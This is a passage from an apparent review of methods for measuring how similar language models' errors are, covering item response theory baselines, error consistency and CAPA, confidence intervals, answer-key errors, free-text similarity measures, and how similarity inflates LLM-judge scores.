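To allow for difficulty, a baseline needs an estimate of how hard each item is. *Item response theory* (IRT), which comes from educational testing, provides one. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and makes the chance of a right answer depend on the difference:

P(right) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

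*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) presents this formula. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A test-taker with ability 1 has a 0.88 chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty −1, a 0.5 chance for an item of difficulty 1, and a 0.12 chance for an item of difficulty 3.

Two common extensions appear in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). One multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a *discrimination* a, which sets how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. For an item of difficulty 0, raising the discrimination from 1 to 3 raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.73 to 0.95 for a test-taker of ability 1, but leaves it at 0.50 for a test-taker of ability 0. The other extension sets a minimum chance of a correct answer, because even a very weak test-taker gets some multiple-choice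 items right by guessing.

IRT also assumes that test-takers' answers are independent once ability and item parameters are fixed, which makes it usable as a baseline. Two models may both fail an item because it is hard, but under the baseline one model's failure provides no further information about the other's.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the abilities and difficulties that make the table of right and wrong answers most probable. An item that most models fail gets a high difficulty, and a model that answers many items correctly gets a high ability.

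For each model and item, the *residual* is the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the predicted probability, which is the part of the result the baseline leaves unexplained. The *residual correlation* of two models is the correlation between their residuals over all items. It is positive if the models tend to do better than predicted, or worse than predicted, on the same items.

In the easy-and-hard example, a baseline that ignores item difficulty predicts 0.60 for every item. A right answer has a residual of +0.40 and a wrong answer has a residual of −0.60. The residual correlation is 0.375, the same as error consistency. A baseline that accounts for difficulty predicts 0.90 for the easy items and 0.30 for the hard ones. A wrong answer then has a residual of −0.90 on an easy item and −0.30 on a hard one, and the residual correlation is zero.

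### What happens to earlier estimates

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) applied this method to the data behind some of the best-known findings of similarity between language models. *Monoculture* here means models agreeing more than they should. They re-examined the estimates in the paper by Kim and colleagues, which Garg had also co-written.

They used two datasets. The first comes from HELM, a Stanford benchmark project, and covers 72 models on 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. The second comes from a Hugging Face leaderboard and covers 451 mostly open-weight models on 11,994 harder questions, usually with ten options. To capture which mistake a model made, they gave each answer option its own row in the data, so the HELM questions became 56,168 rows. A model succeeds on the right option's row by choosing that option and on a wrong option's row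 by not choosing it, so a tempting wrong option gets its own high difficulty.

They then compared four baselines. The first two followed Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. The third was an IRT baseline that let ability vary between models but gave every item the same difficulty, and the fourth let difficulty vary too. The first three showed widespread positive correlation in both datasets. Under the fourth, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The results changed little when they went back to one row per question.

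The slightly negative values come from fitting a difficulty to each item, and are not a sign of diversity. The fit makes the residuals on each item sum to roughly zero, so if some models did better than predicted, others must have done worse. If the sum is exactly zero and the residuals of all m models have equal variance, the average correlation between models is −1/(m − 1), which is about −0.01 for 72 models and −0.11 for ten.

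Test designers see the same effect when they correlate pairs of questions instead of pairs of test-takers. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, quotes the psychometrician Yen's approximation, which has the same form. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions*, a study of an eyesight questionnaire, follows advice to flag a correlation only if it is at least 0.2 above the average correlation across all pairs. That threshold comes from simulated questionnaires and may not suit language models, but comparing each pair of models with the average instead of with zero still makes sense.

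### Similar models can hide their own similarity

The fourth baseline estimates question difficulty from the models' own answers, so if the models all share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard. This result therefore does not by itself show that earlier work mistook difficulty for similarity.

In the four-item test with P, Q and R, P gets items 1 and 2 right and items 3 and 4 wrong. If we fit a Rasch model to P and two exact copies of it, the fit will make items 1 and 2 extremely easy and items 3 and 4 extremely hard, and it will predict every answer almost perfectly. The residuals are then close to zero, so the three identical models show no excess correlation. Now add R, which is right exactly where the copies are wrong. All four models have the same accuracy, so the best prediction for each item is the share of models that got it right, which is 0.75 for items 1 and 2 and 0.25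 for items 3 and 4. P and its copies each have residuals of +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which correlate perfectly with one another. Their answers haven't changed, but their similarity is now visible because R disagrees with them.

Jo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained 57 small classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were of two other types. When the researchers fitted the baseline to the random forests alone, the forests did not look correlated. The forests began to look correlated as the researchers added the other types, and then 25 artificial models that succeeded at random. The same happened on HELM when they started with OpenAI's models and gradually added those of other developers. In the uniform groups, the fit had given many items extreme difficulty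 estimates.

Low residual correlation on HELM could therefore mean that the models are independent once difficulty is accounted for, or that they are all so similar that the fit wrongly attributes their shared errors to difficulty. The second experiment shows that this misattribution can happen, but not that it happened for HELM as a whole.

Estimating difficulty from data outside the group of models would avoid the circularity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated difficulty for a panel of judges from disagreement among human annotators, and most of the correlation between the judges' errors remained after accounting for it. But the questions that people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for language models.

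### A baseline that explains everything

A baseline could include more than difficulty. Some models are better at mathematics and others at reading, so an evaluator might give each model two abilities, or ten. There is no natural point at which to stop adding abilities, because Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers from a group of models, some baseline exists under which the models are independent.

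To prove this, we give each item a hidden label that lists exactly which models get it right. For S and T, there are four labels: both right (55 items), only S right (25), only T right (5) and both wrong (15). Among items with the same label, each model's result is certain, so one model's result adds no information about the other's. The labels therefore account for all the correlation between S and T. For m models, 2ᵐ labels are always enough.

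Such a baseline is useless because it describes the data without explaining any of it, but ordinary baselines can gradually approach it. Each ability added to an IRT baseline can only improve the best possible fit, and Jo and colleagues saw residual correlations move toward zero on both datasets as they raised the number of abilities from 1 to 64. HELM has only 72 models, so 64 abilities is nearly one per model.

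A similarity score can't show by itself that two models are independent or suspiciously alike, because it depends on the baseline. The score may be low because the baseline already accounts for the similarity, or high because the baseline omits a harmless reason for the models to agree. The evaluator has to decide which reasons count as harmless, since the statistics can't determine that.

### The case for the simpler baseline

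One reason to keep the accuracy-only baseline is that people harmed by shared errors may not care what caused them. If a hospital uses two models to check each other, the check can fail whenever both are wrong, whether because the case was hard or because the models had the same training data.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much protection a group of programs can lose when some inputs are harder than others, even if nothing else links the programs' failures. They used an invented but plausible spread of difficulty, in which a single program failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would cut that rate by more than five orders of magnitude. With uneven difficulty, the same vote cut it by about two orders of magnitude, and it took seventeen programs to match the reliability expected of five with independent failures.

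Recent experiments with language models show similar losses. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program written by AI agents and counted 429 cases of versions failing together, compared with about 115 expected under independence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging across the 15 would have cut the bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87. The actual factor was 1.00, meaning no reduction. Subtracting the effect of difficulty from these figures would hide a loss that users need to know about.

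The other reason is that a question's difficulty may itself result from similarity between the models. A question can be hard for every model because it requires long reasoning, or because all the developers trained on the same web pages and those pages repeat the same mistake. An IRT baseline treats both as difficulty, so it is unsuitable for anyone who wants to count the effects of shared training data as similarity.

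The choice of baseline depends on the claim. For a claim about consequences, such as how many errors a second model will catch, the accuracy-only baseline is better. For a claim that two particular models are connected, or that a judge favours one candidate over another, the baseline should include difficulty. If the judge and every candidate make the same mistake on a question, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays mostly unchanged. The ranking changes when the judge shares an error with some candidates but not others, which is closer to what a residual correlation measures.

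### Guidelines, and two verdicts

Jo and colleagues recommend three steps. First, the evaluator should choose and justify a varied set of models and questions, along with a few reasonable baselines. The baselines should be based on a theory of how the models behave, and the evaluator should say which sources of agreement are expected and which are being measured. Second, the evaluator should calculate the results under each baseline. The conclusion is defensible if the results agree; if they don't, the third step is to find out why.

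The baselines disagreed on the researchers' own data, so they fitted an IRT baseline with two abilities per model and looked at how the models spread out. On HELM, the two abilities reduced to one, which closely tracked overall accuracy. A single ability plus item difficulty therefore describes the HELM results well, but the researchers do not conclude that the models are independent, because the group may be too uniform to reveal what its members share. They consider this plausible on the grounds that HELM contains only closed-source models. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it also includes open-weight models, which weakens the explanation.

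On the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy. The clusters matched who had contributed the models, which family they belonged to and how they had been built better than they matched the researchers' first explanation, that some models were better at mathematics and others at reading. The models' accuracies by type of question did not support that explanation. Adding a second ability to the IRT baseline would therefore have absorbed the effects of common origin, which are part of what the researchers wanted to measure. They kept the simpler baseline and concluded that some monoculture exists among these models.

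The Hugging Face verdict is the stronger of the two because it rests on a visible pattern with a plausible cause. It still depends on counting a shared origin as similarity. That choice seems right for studying judges, because a shared origin might bias their judgments.

### Sampling error

Even with the right baseline, a score from a limited number of items is uncertain. A different set of 100 questions would probably have given S and T a different error consistency. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that researchers have usually reported error consistency without saying how far off it might be.

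They start from a simple way to generate results with a known error consistency. The first classifier gets each item right with a fixed probability. For each item, the second classifier copies the first one's result with probability c and otherwise generates its own independently, with the same accuracy. Error consistency then equals c. For example, with an accuracy of 0.75 and c = 0.5, the two match on all of the copied half and on 0.625 of the rest, or 0.8125 overall. Chance overlap is 0.625, so error consistency is (0.8125 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625) = 0.5.

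If the accuracies differ, the share of copied results depends on which classifier copied the other. The results for S and T would arise if T copied 44% of its results from S, or if S copied 29% of its results from T. The direction matters to the interpretation unless the classifier being copied is right exactly half the time, in which case error consistency equals the copied share whatever the other classifier's accuracy. Models can also have similar errors without copying, and the two in the easy-and-hard example have an error consistency of 0.375 even though neither copied anything.

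An evaluator can use this device to plan a test before collecting data, by simulating thousands of tests with chosen accuracies, error consistency and number of items. The range that holds the middle 95% of the measured values shows how precise the real test will be. Klein and colleagues did this for a true error consistency of 0.5, where their simulated intervals were widest, and found a width of about 0.2 at 400 trials.

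The table gives approximate widths for two equally accurate models with a true error consistency of 0.5, calculated with the large-sample formula from Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969).

| Accuracy of both models | 400 items | 1,000 items | 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items. High accuracy widens the interval because the measure depends on errors, and accurate models make few of them. If one model is always right, error consistency is 0 no matter how the other performs. On a small test, a very accurate model can get every item right by luck, and the resulting zeros pull the average estimate below the true value.

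The standard way to calculate a confidence interval from collected data is the *bootstrap*. An evaluator randomly draws as many items as the test contains, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator keeps both models' results for each item together, recalculates the score, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval. Klein and colleagues note that the method should also work for related measures such as CAPA. For S and T, the large-sample formula gives an interval for error consistency of about 0.14 to 0.49, and a bootstrap should give something close. So 100 items are enough to show that S and T overlap more than their accuracies imply, but not whether they do so slightly or a lot.

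A related calculation estimates how large a score two independent models might reach by luck. Geirhos and colleagues simulated 100,000 experiments with 160 trials each to find the range of such scores, because the interval Cohen had derived for kappa was wrong, though many publications still used it. Klein and colleagues use the same idea in a significance test that also accounts for uncertainty about the two models' accuracies.

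Such tests assume the accuracy-only baseline. On 1,000 items, the two unrelated models from the easy-and-hard example would have a confidence interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.43, so the test would firmly reject independence. More items would only strengthen the rejection. The interval measures uncertainty from sampling items, not error from choosing the wrong baseline.

Klein and colleagues also recalculated a well-known comparison of 52 image-recognition networks with human observers. The main finding, that people were more consistent with one another than any network was with them, still held. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Across the resampled datasets, the average Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. (The paper gives 88%, but tau is the share of pairs in the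 same order minus the share in the opposite order.) On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten networks other than the leader could have been second.

Two scores can differ even when their intervals overlap. All the networks saw the same pictures, so unusually hard ones would have affected them together. To find out whether a judge is more similar to one candidate than to another, it is better to calculate both scores on each resampled set of items and take an interval for the difference.

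### How many items to use, and what to report

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. They suggest 75% partly because human participants lose motivation if a task is too hard. For comparisons between language models, accuracies from 50% to 75% should work at least as well, provided the models are not close to guessing. Strong models therefore need a test hard enough to keep their accuracy well below 100%.

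Estimating how often two models agree when both are wrong takes more items, because only the joint failures count. Two independent models with 75% accuracy will both fail on about 62 of 1,000 items, and two with 90% accuracy on about 10. S and T had 15 joint failures, so their agreement rate of 0.60 has an interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.80. This barely excludes the one in three expected if each model chose among the wrong answers at random.

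A similarity score is hard to interpret without the following details:

- the number of items, both models' accuracies and the number of joint failures;
- the score under the accuracy-only baseline and under one that includes difficulty, with an interval for each;
- the models used to estimate difficulty, and who made them;
- any check of the answer key for errors.

The interval for the baseline that accounts for item difficulty should come from refitting the whole baseline on each resampled set of items. Jo and colleagues report that their estimates vary by only about 0.0001 for a fixed set of models and questions, but a new sample of questions would change them much more. Resampling items doesn't account for the choice of models. A direct check, suggested by Jo and colleagues' second experiment, is to remove one developer's models at a time, refit, and see whether the correlation between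 the remaining pairs changes.

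## How similar models turn out to be

Language models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by guessing at random, even when different companies built them. It is harder to tell how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the tests.

### Shared wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest survey. One of their datasets, from HELM, covers 71 models on the four-option questions of MMLU, a test of exam-style knowledge. Another, from the Hugging Face leaderboard, covers 349 models on 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options. Many models on that leaderboard are individuals' adaptations of well-known models, so the researchers included at most five from each of these individuals.

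When two models on Hugging Face both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice. On HELM the figures were 60% and 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than random choice would predict, so a few closely related pairs can't explain the high averages.

The researchers then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 0.066 to the agreement rate and sharing a base architecture added 0.076. On HELM, where developers often keep the architecture secret, sharing a developer added 0.022. Agreement also varied with the models' accuracy. The table shows the agreement rates predicted by the regression for two unrelated models, where "strong" means one standard deviation above the average accuracy and "weak" means one below.

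| Pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| One weak, one strong | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Both strong | 0.45 | 0.74 |

On HELM, agreement is 0.22 higher between two strong models than between two weak ones, ten times the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the difference is only 0.05, less than the effect of a shared developer. As a model on Hugging Face improves, its mistakes become more like those of strong models and slightly less like those of weak ones.

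These estimates are less precise than the paper's very small standard errors suggest. The Hugging Face regression has 60,726 pairs but only 349 models, so each model appears in 348 pairs. The standard errors seem to have been calculated as if the pairs were independent.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues studied how similarity relates to accuracy. They took 130 official releases from the same Hugging Face leaderboard and sorted them into five groups by accuracy. For each model, they calculated the average CAPA with models in its group from other developers. They left out pairs from the same developer because companies often build new models from older ones.

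Average CAPA rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on a set of 23 reasoning tasks. It also rose within individual subjects. The CAPA result doesn't independently confirm the Hugging Face result, because both studies used the same leaderboard. HELM provides separate evidence, and the trend is stronger there. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

If better models are also more confident in their answers, this could explain part of the rise in CAPA, because confidence alone raises the score. But Goel and colleagues report the same trend, though less clearly, with other measures, and Kim and colleagues' agreement rate doesn't use probabilities. Confidence is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend.

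It is a bigger problem for another of their findings, that the trend is steeper among models with extra training to follow instructions. To see whether architecture matters, they compared two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Falcon3 model, one a standard transformer and the other built on an alternative design called Mamba, with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The CAPA scores were:

| Pair | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
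|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar instruction data. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from the instruction-trained models' overconfidence. A score of 0.01 also doesn't show that two base models are independent, because models with very uncertain predictions score low even when compared with copies of themselves.

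Question difficulty could also explain the similarity. Goel and colleagues grouped the questions by how many models got them right and found that CAPA was roughly the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. This suggests that hard questions alone don't produce the similarity. But they averaged over models of all accuracies, so the check doesn't show whether better models are still more alike on questions of equal difficulty. When Jo and colleagues included question difficulty in the baseline, the correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards.

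The trend could also arise without models becoming more alike. Better models make fewer careless mistakes, and their remaining mistakes tend to fall on questions with a difficult step, a plausible wrong option or an error in the answer key. Any of these can lead unrelated models to the same answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may be more likely to choose them.

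Two models that give the same wrong answer to a hard question have still both made a mistake. But if the answer key is wrong, the answer they share may be right even though it is marked wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a sample of MMLU questions by hand, using the original source where it could be found. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites its estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. These errors can include ambiguous questions and questions with two correct options, as well as mistakes in the answer key. The Jais team also audited a dialectal Arabic version of MMLU and removed 6.0% of its questions, about half of them because the answer key was wrong.

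If the same proportion holds for the original MMLU, about 3% of its questions have a wrong key. To see what that could do, suppose two models independently choose the truly correct option with a fixed probability and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. On a test where 3% of the keys are wrong, they would get these results:

| Chance of choosing the true answer | Measured accuracy | Agreement when both count as wrong | CAPA, hard labels |
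|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

The models are independent in every row, yet both measures rise steeply with accuracy. The strongest pair shares only two or three real mistakes in 1,000 questions, but both models are marked wrong on 29 of the 30 questions where the answer key is wrong. A few errors in the key can therefore make capable models look similar.

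Wrong answer keys can't explain all of the overlap on HELM. The closely matched models from Google and Writer, for example, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, more than three times the estimated share of MMLU questions with any error. Wrong keys should also matter less on MMLU-Pro, where Llama 3.1 70B got only 51% of a large subset right in tests by Goel and colleagues. They matter most for very accurate models, which now include most leading ones. Recalculating agreement using only questions that have passed an audit would test their effect directly.

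*From Small to Large* (2026), a medical evaluation, shows how large the problem can be with recent models. Its researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 questions, including 107 that all twelve models in the study had missed. Claude answered each question without seeing the models' answers, then assessed the answer key. A second reviewer tried to defend the key, and Claude's flag stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key. On 94 of the missed questions, at least eight models had given the same "wrong" answer. The flag stood for 59 of these, and for 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models'.

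So more than half of the most widely shared errors may be faults in the test. The figure could be too high, because the auditor is also a language model and would wrongly flag the answer key if it made the same mistake as the twelve models. The researchers have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

The order of the answer options can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. Rotating the options is therefore an easy precaution when measuring shared mistakes.

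### Forecasts, ratings and estimates

Evidence from other tasks avoids the problems of multiple choice but has problems of its own. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models, and the average correlation hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

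That conclusion is too strong, because both errors in each pair are calculated by subtracting the same outcome, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters choose random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.083, so the errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75. Spiro found a correlation close to this and compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from an earlier publication that used different questions.

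A better test would correlate the forecasts separately among events that happened and events that didn't. All three models in Spiro's data overestimated the chance of "yes", by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, which is one sign of similarity that doesn't depend on the correlation.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset has the same weakness. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted their own ratings of the same pairs from the models' ratings to get each model's errors. For models from different companies with average accuracy, these errors correlated at 0.65. But any quirk in the human ratings enters every model's errors, so some of this correlation comes from the human ratings.

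*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* provides firmer evidence because it removes the part of each error that depends on the size of the true answer. After this correction, the 15 models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. Removing questions with suspected errors in the answer key changed the average error per question by only 5.3%. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

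Some leading models seem to err differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from the intended ones on 62 tasks. Scores within one cluster of models correlated at 0.90 on average, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two models that deviated least, correlated at only 0.12. With 62 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, far below 0.90. If this holds more widely, the best models are not always the most similar.

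### Ways to compare free text

Most answers from chatbots are free text, which has no options to match. There are three main ways to compare it.

**Word overlap.** ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, while BLEU counts short runs of consecutive words that they share. Both are easy to compute but are unreliable measures of similarity in meaning. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share three of their four words but express different ideas. "Hours flow past like water" has no words in common with the first sentence but means much the same.

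Embedding similarity compares the vectors that an embedding model produces for two texts. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. This method can recognise a paraphrase, but it also gives high scores to any two texts on the same topic.

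**Matching of stated content** breaks two texts into sentences and looks for a counterpart to each sentence in the other text. It gives more credit for making the same points than for sharing a topic.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such measures with human ratings. Eight annotators rated how similar 90 pairs of chatbot responses were in meaning and, separately, in form (how they were written). Each pair received three ratings. The rank correlation with the ratings for meaning was 0.61 for sentence matching, 0.54 for BLEU, 0.53 for ROUGE-L and only 0.42 for embeddings of whole responses, the most popular method. With only 90 pairs, the order of these measures is uncertain.

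Embeddings predicted people's ratings of form even less well, with a correlation of 0.14 that was not statistically significant. The best predictor of those ratings was whether both responses used lists. People's ratings of overall similarity depended mainly on meaning, but form contributed separately.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its baseline

The best-known results on free text compare embeddings of whole responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 real chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a story, and had 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their advertisements for iPhone cases shared several phrases. The paper's title refers to this convergence and to each model's tendency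 to repeat itself.

By comparison, randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline, because most random pairs answer different requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than those pairs.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline in the original study's data. They paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They identified different ideas using clusters of embeddings in one analysis and labels from a language model in another. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, at the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

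Some excess similarity remains above the new baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs of repeated answers from the same model scored above 0.8, whereas only 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs did. Because the 61% comes from comparing each model with itself, it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they copy one another.

Models also tend to give answers with similar content. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river. In the original study, which used 43 models, 90.2% did. But the river is an old human metaphor for time, and people might choose it nearly as often. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

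Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' responses on creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. That result also relied on embeddings, so it may partly reflect shared style or topics.

### Similar content in different words

Qiu and colleagues measured meaning and wording separately in a larger comparison. They collected at least 30 responses from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended requests. The models included several from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers used smaller models because sampling the largest ones so many times would have been expensive, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

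For each of 25 measures, they calculated the average distance between two responses from one model, between responses from two models, and between random responses to any request. They combined the three into a score:

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

N is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random responses. Five of the measures gave these results:

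| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The low scores for wording and closing phrases show that models have recognisable habits. The high score for embeddings is less informative, because the random responses mostly answer different requests, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues. If the random distance for embeddings were about 0.29, the value Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, N would fall from 0.905 to about 0.6. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different embedding models.

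The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging over time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings and found that the diversity of responses fell significantly over three years of releases. Qiu and colleagues studied fifteen open-weight models from five families and found that the embedding distance between models fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, but the distance on sentence matching rose by 9.6% and the distance in closing phrases rose by 169%. Of the 21 measures on which the distance changed significantly, 14 showed models moving apart. Meanwhile, individual models became more repetitive on most measures.

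Sentence matching came closest to people's judgments of meaning, so its result deserves more weight than the one from embeddings. However, the families didn't include models of the same size every year, so a change in size could explain some of the trend.

### Why free text lacks an equivalent of CAPA

None of these measures corrects for accuracy. CAPA's correction requires knowing whether each answer is right, whether two answers are the same, and how often independent wrong answers would match. The exact-match version of CAPA covers short answers, but a travel post about Hawaii has no correct version, so it has no accuracy to correct for. The nearest substitute for chance agreement would be the similarity of good posts by unrelated human writers, a kind of baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues were unable to collect.

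When models write long answers to questions with a definite solution, an evaluator can extract the final answers and use the exact-match formula, but this ignores the reasoning. Another model could check whether two responses make the same reasoning mistake, but that model would also be a judge, so its similarity to the models being compared might affect the result.

Goel and colleagues leave a similarity measure for free text to future work. In their experiments with judges, they gave the candidate models each question in both free-text and multiple-choice form. The judges marked the free-text answers, and the researchers calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers.

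## Testing a judge that marks answers right or wrong

Suppose a judge has no reference answer and marks an answer right only if it matches the one the judge would have given. Real judges are less rigid, but this rule is a good starting point because anyone with both models' answers can calculate its effect on a candidate's score.

### When the judge's own answers are the key

Under this rule, a candidate gains a mark whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge, and loses one whenever it is right and the judge is wrong:

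judged accuracy = true accuracy + share of items where both give the same wrong answer − share of items where only the candidate is right

In the 100-question example, let S be the judge and T the candidate. T is right on 60 questions. S wrongly accepts the 9 mistakes that match its own and wrongly rejects T's 5 right answers to questions that S got wrong, so T's judged accuracy is (60 + 9 − 5)/100 = 64%. This is also the raw agreement between the two models, because S marks an answer right only when it matches its own.

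Now suppose S marks another candidate that is also 60% accurate but independent of S:

| Candidate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 55 of 60 | 9 of 40 | 64% |
| Independent model | 48 of 60 | about 3 of 40 | 51% |

The two candidates are equally good, but S scores T 13 points higher than the independent model. S only compares answers, so the gap doesn't come from T's style or from S identifying T as a related model. About half of the gap arises because S rejects 12 of the independent model's right answers and only 5 of T's. A judge can therefore favour similar models partly by rejecting more right answers from other models.

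The rule also limits how high a good candidate can score. A perfect candidate would get only 80% from S, because S is wrong on 20 of the 100 questions, while an exact copy of S would get 100%.

On hard labels, judged accuracy equals chance agreement plus CAPA times (1 − chance agreement). For S and T, that is 0.507 + 0.27 × 0.493 = 0.64. If both accuracies stay fixed, every extra 0.1 of CAPA adds about 5 points to T's judged accuracy. A judge relying only on its own knowledge can therefore give higher scores to more similar candidates, so finding this pattern in an experiment does not by itself show that anything else affects the scores.

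### The same rule on real models

Kim and colleagues applied this rule to the two leaderboards they had used to study shared mistakes. As judges, they used the most accurate model from each company on HELM and the most accurate model of each base architecture on Hugging Face. They marked all the other models against each judge's answers and compared the results with the models' true accuracies. They calculated this from existing answers, without having any model read or assess another's.

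Each judge overestimated the accuracy of candidates weaker than itself and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. It often favored candidates from its own company or with its own architecture the most.

The judge marks down stronger candidates because they are right on many items that it gets wrong. If T judges S, the agreement is still 64%, but S's true accuracy is 80%, so it loses 16 points. The inflated scores of weaker candidates are more informative, because the rule alone doesn't produce them. With four options, an independent candidate loses marks whenever its true accuracy is above 25%, the rate for guessing. Weaker candidates on HELM gained marks because they shared so many of the judge's mistakes.

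The effect can be very large for closely matched models, such as the Google and Writer pair. If either model marked the other, it would accept almost all of their shared mistakes. This would add about 22 points to the other model's score, before any deduction for right answers that the judge marked wrong.

Some of the measured inflation may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 3% of items, a perfect judge will appear to inflate a perfect candidate's score by 3 points.

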